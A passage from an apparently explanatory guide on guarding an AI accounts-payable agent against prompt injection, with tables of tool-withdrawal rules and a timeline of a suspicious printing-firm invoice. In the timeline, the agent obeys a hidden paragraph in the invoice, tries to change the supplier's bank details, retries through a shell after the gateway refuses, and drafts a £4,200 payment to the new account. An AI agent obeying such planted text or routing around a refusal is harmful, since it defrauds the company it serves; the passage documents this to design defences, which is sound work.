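| 14:30 | 31 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| 14:40 | 28 | Allowed | Withdrawn |
| 14:50 | 24 | Allowed | Withdrawn |
| 15:00 | 23 | Allowed | Withdrawn |
| 15:10 | 24 | Allowed | Withdrawn |
| 15:20 | 22 | Allowed | Allowed |

The second rule cuts the number of changes from four to two, but the agent spends 70 minutes without the permission instead of 20. The company has to choose the thresholds and waiting time based on its own costs. The delay should apply only to restoration, since a delayed withdrawal would give an attacker time to act.

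Waiting doesn't solve this problem for the accounts agent, because every invoice triggers a withdrawal. If the agent reads and pays 40 invoices one at a time, the harness has to withdraw the tools and start a fresh session 40 times. The harness could instead use a separate quarantined model, as described earlier, for each invoice, so the agent can pay all 40 in one later session.

### The suspicious invoice from start to finish

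Suppose the accounts agent still reads its own invoices, and the harness closes a fence before each one. The suspicious invoice from the printing firm might then lead to these events:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 13:58 | The agent pays the courier £380, and the bank confirms the payment. |
| 13:59 | The agent asks to open the printing firm's invoice. The harness makes it record the courier's payment first. |
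| 14:00 | The harness withdraws the write tools and `fetch_web`, and supplies `view_record`, a confined shell and a tool for drafting payments. It confirms that a test write fails, then shows the agent the invoice. |
| 14:01 | The agent obeys the hidden paragraph and tries to change the firm's account number. The gateway refuses and remembers the effect. |
| 14:02 | The agent tries the same change through the shell, which has no network access, so the command fails. |
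| 14:03 | The agent drafts a £4,200 payment to the new account. The gateway recognises the account number from the refused change and alerts the manager. |
| 14:20 | The manager telephones the firm, using the number in the ledger, and learns that it hasn't changed banks. |
| 14:30 | The manager deletes the draft, quarantines the invoice and approves the return of the tools. The harness ends the session. |
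| 14:31 | A new session starts with a list of bills built from the ledger and the bank's records. The harness restores the tools and confirms that a test write succeeds. |

The manager has to call the number in the ledger because the one on the invoice might belong to the fraudster. The new session should also keep blocking changes to the printing firm's bank details. ClawSentry's memory lasts only for a session, so the company would have to carry this record over itself.

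If the firm really had changed banks, the manager would enter the new account number personally, remove the refused effect from the record and approve one payment of £4,200 to that account. The agent could then make the payment in the new session without reading the invoice again.

The agent spends 31 minutes without its write tools. During that time, the company can still pay its other bills through another session that has never read the suspicious invoice and shares no notes with the first.
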